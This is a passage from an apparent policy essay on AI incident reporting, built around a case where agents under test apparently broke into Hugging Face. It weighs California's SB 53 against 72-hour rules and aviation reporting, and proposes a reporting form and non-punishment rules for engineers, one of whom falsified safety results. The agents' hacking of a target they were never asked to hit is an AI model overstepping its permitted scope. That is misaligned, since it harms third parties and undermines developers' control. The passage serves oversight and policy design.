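| 16–19 July | Someone who ran the test and read Hugging Face's disclosure | That the dates and methods resembled the agents' activity | They would be linking their own team to a break-in on thin evidence |
| From 20 July | Staff who had designed or approved the test | What they had assumed, checked or overlooked | The company is now looking for the cause |

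The earliest report would have been the most valuable, because it could have prevented the attack, but AI law does the least to encourage it. No incident had yet occurred for a company to disclose, but a European aircraft designer who found a comparable weakness would probably have had to report it within 72 hours and would have been protected for doing so.

SB 53 probably did not require a report even after the attack, because a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury, which a break-in at a software company normally does not. The category for models that deceive their developer might apply, but it excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to provoke. The company could argue that it had asked the agents to hack, and a regulator could answer that the company had not asked them to hack Hugging Face.

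If the California law applied and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, the deadline for reporting it was 4 August. Under a 72-hour rule like New York's, the deadline would have been 23 July. If an employee had recognised the agents' activity on 17 July, and that counted as discovery, the 72 hours would have ended on 20 July, the day the company reached its own conclusion.

### A form and a rule for AI companies

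A useful form can be short. It should ask:

- what happened or could have happened, when, and on which model and system;
- what should have prevented it, and whether that safeguard failed, was missing or worked by luck;
- whether the danger is continuing, and who needs to know immediately;
- where the logs and test results are;
- what the reporter did or decided that may have contributed, including any instructions they received;
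- how to contact the reporter, on a separate page that the recipient removes.

The reporting form should not ask who is to blame or why the person is reporting. Its first page should state what the scheme does not cover, so that nobody admits to something in the mistaken belief that the scheme protects them.

Reports should go to a safety unit outside the reporter's chain of management, or preferably to an outside body that serves several developers and has no power to punish. An outside body could also warn other companies whose systems have the same fault. Removing names will protect reporters less on a small AI team than in aviation, where thousands of pilots use the same runways, so the promise not to punish matters more in AI than anonymity.

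That promise should bind the employer. If someone reports within 72 hours of recognising the problem, the company should not discipline them, or anyone else the report mentions, for the errors it describes. The 72 hours have to start at recognition because a choice about training data may turn out to be a mistake only months later. The company can still retrain people, check their other work or take them off sensitive systems, provided it would do the same if it had learned of the error another way.

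The exclusion should be narrower than aviation's. Pilots and mechanics have detailed standards that make some risks obvious, but AI engineers often disagree about which risks are serious. A company should withhold the waiver only from someone who, without direction or pressure, knowingly falsified safety results or disabled a safeguard. Even then, it should not punish the person for making the report.

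Engineer A gets the full waiver, whether A built the faulty part of the filter or only failed to notice the fault. If A keeps making the same error, the company can give the work to someone else.

Engineer B also gets the waiver, because B signed on a manager's instruction. B's report has to mention the instruction, since the pressure to sign is part of how the fault got through. The manager can get the same protection by reporting promptly. A manager who knew the test was incomplete and concealed it should lose that protection, as a supervisor would under the European aviation rules.

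Engineer C does not get the waiver. The company can discipline C for the falsification, but it should have to prove the falsification from logs and repeated tests, as the FAA must when a violation is deliberate but not criminal. The company should also count a prompt confession in C's favour and redo every test C handled. Few people in C's position will come forward on those terms. A colleague who repeats one of C's tests and gets a different result is more likely to come forward, and the form lets that colleague report the mismatch without accusing C.
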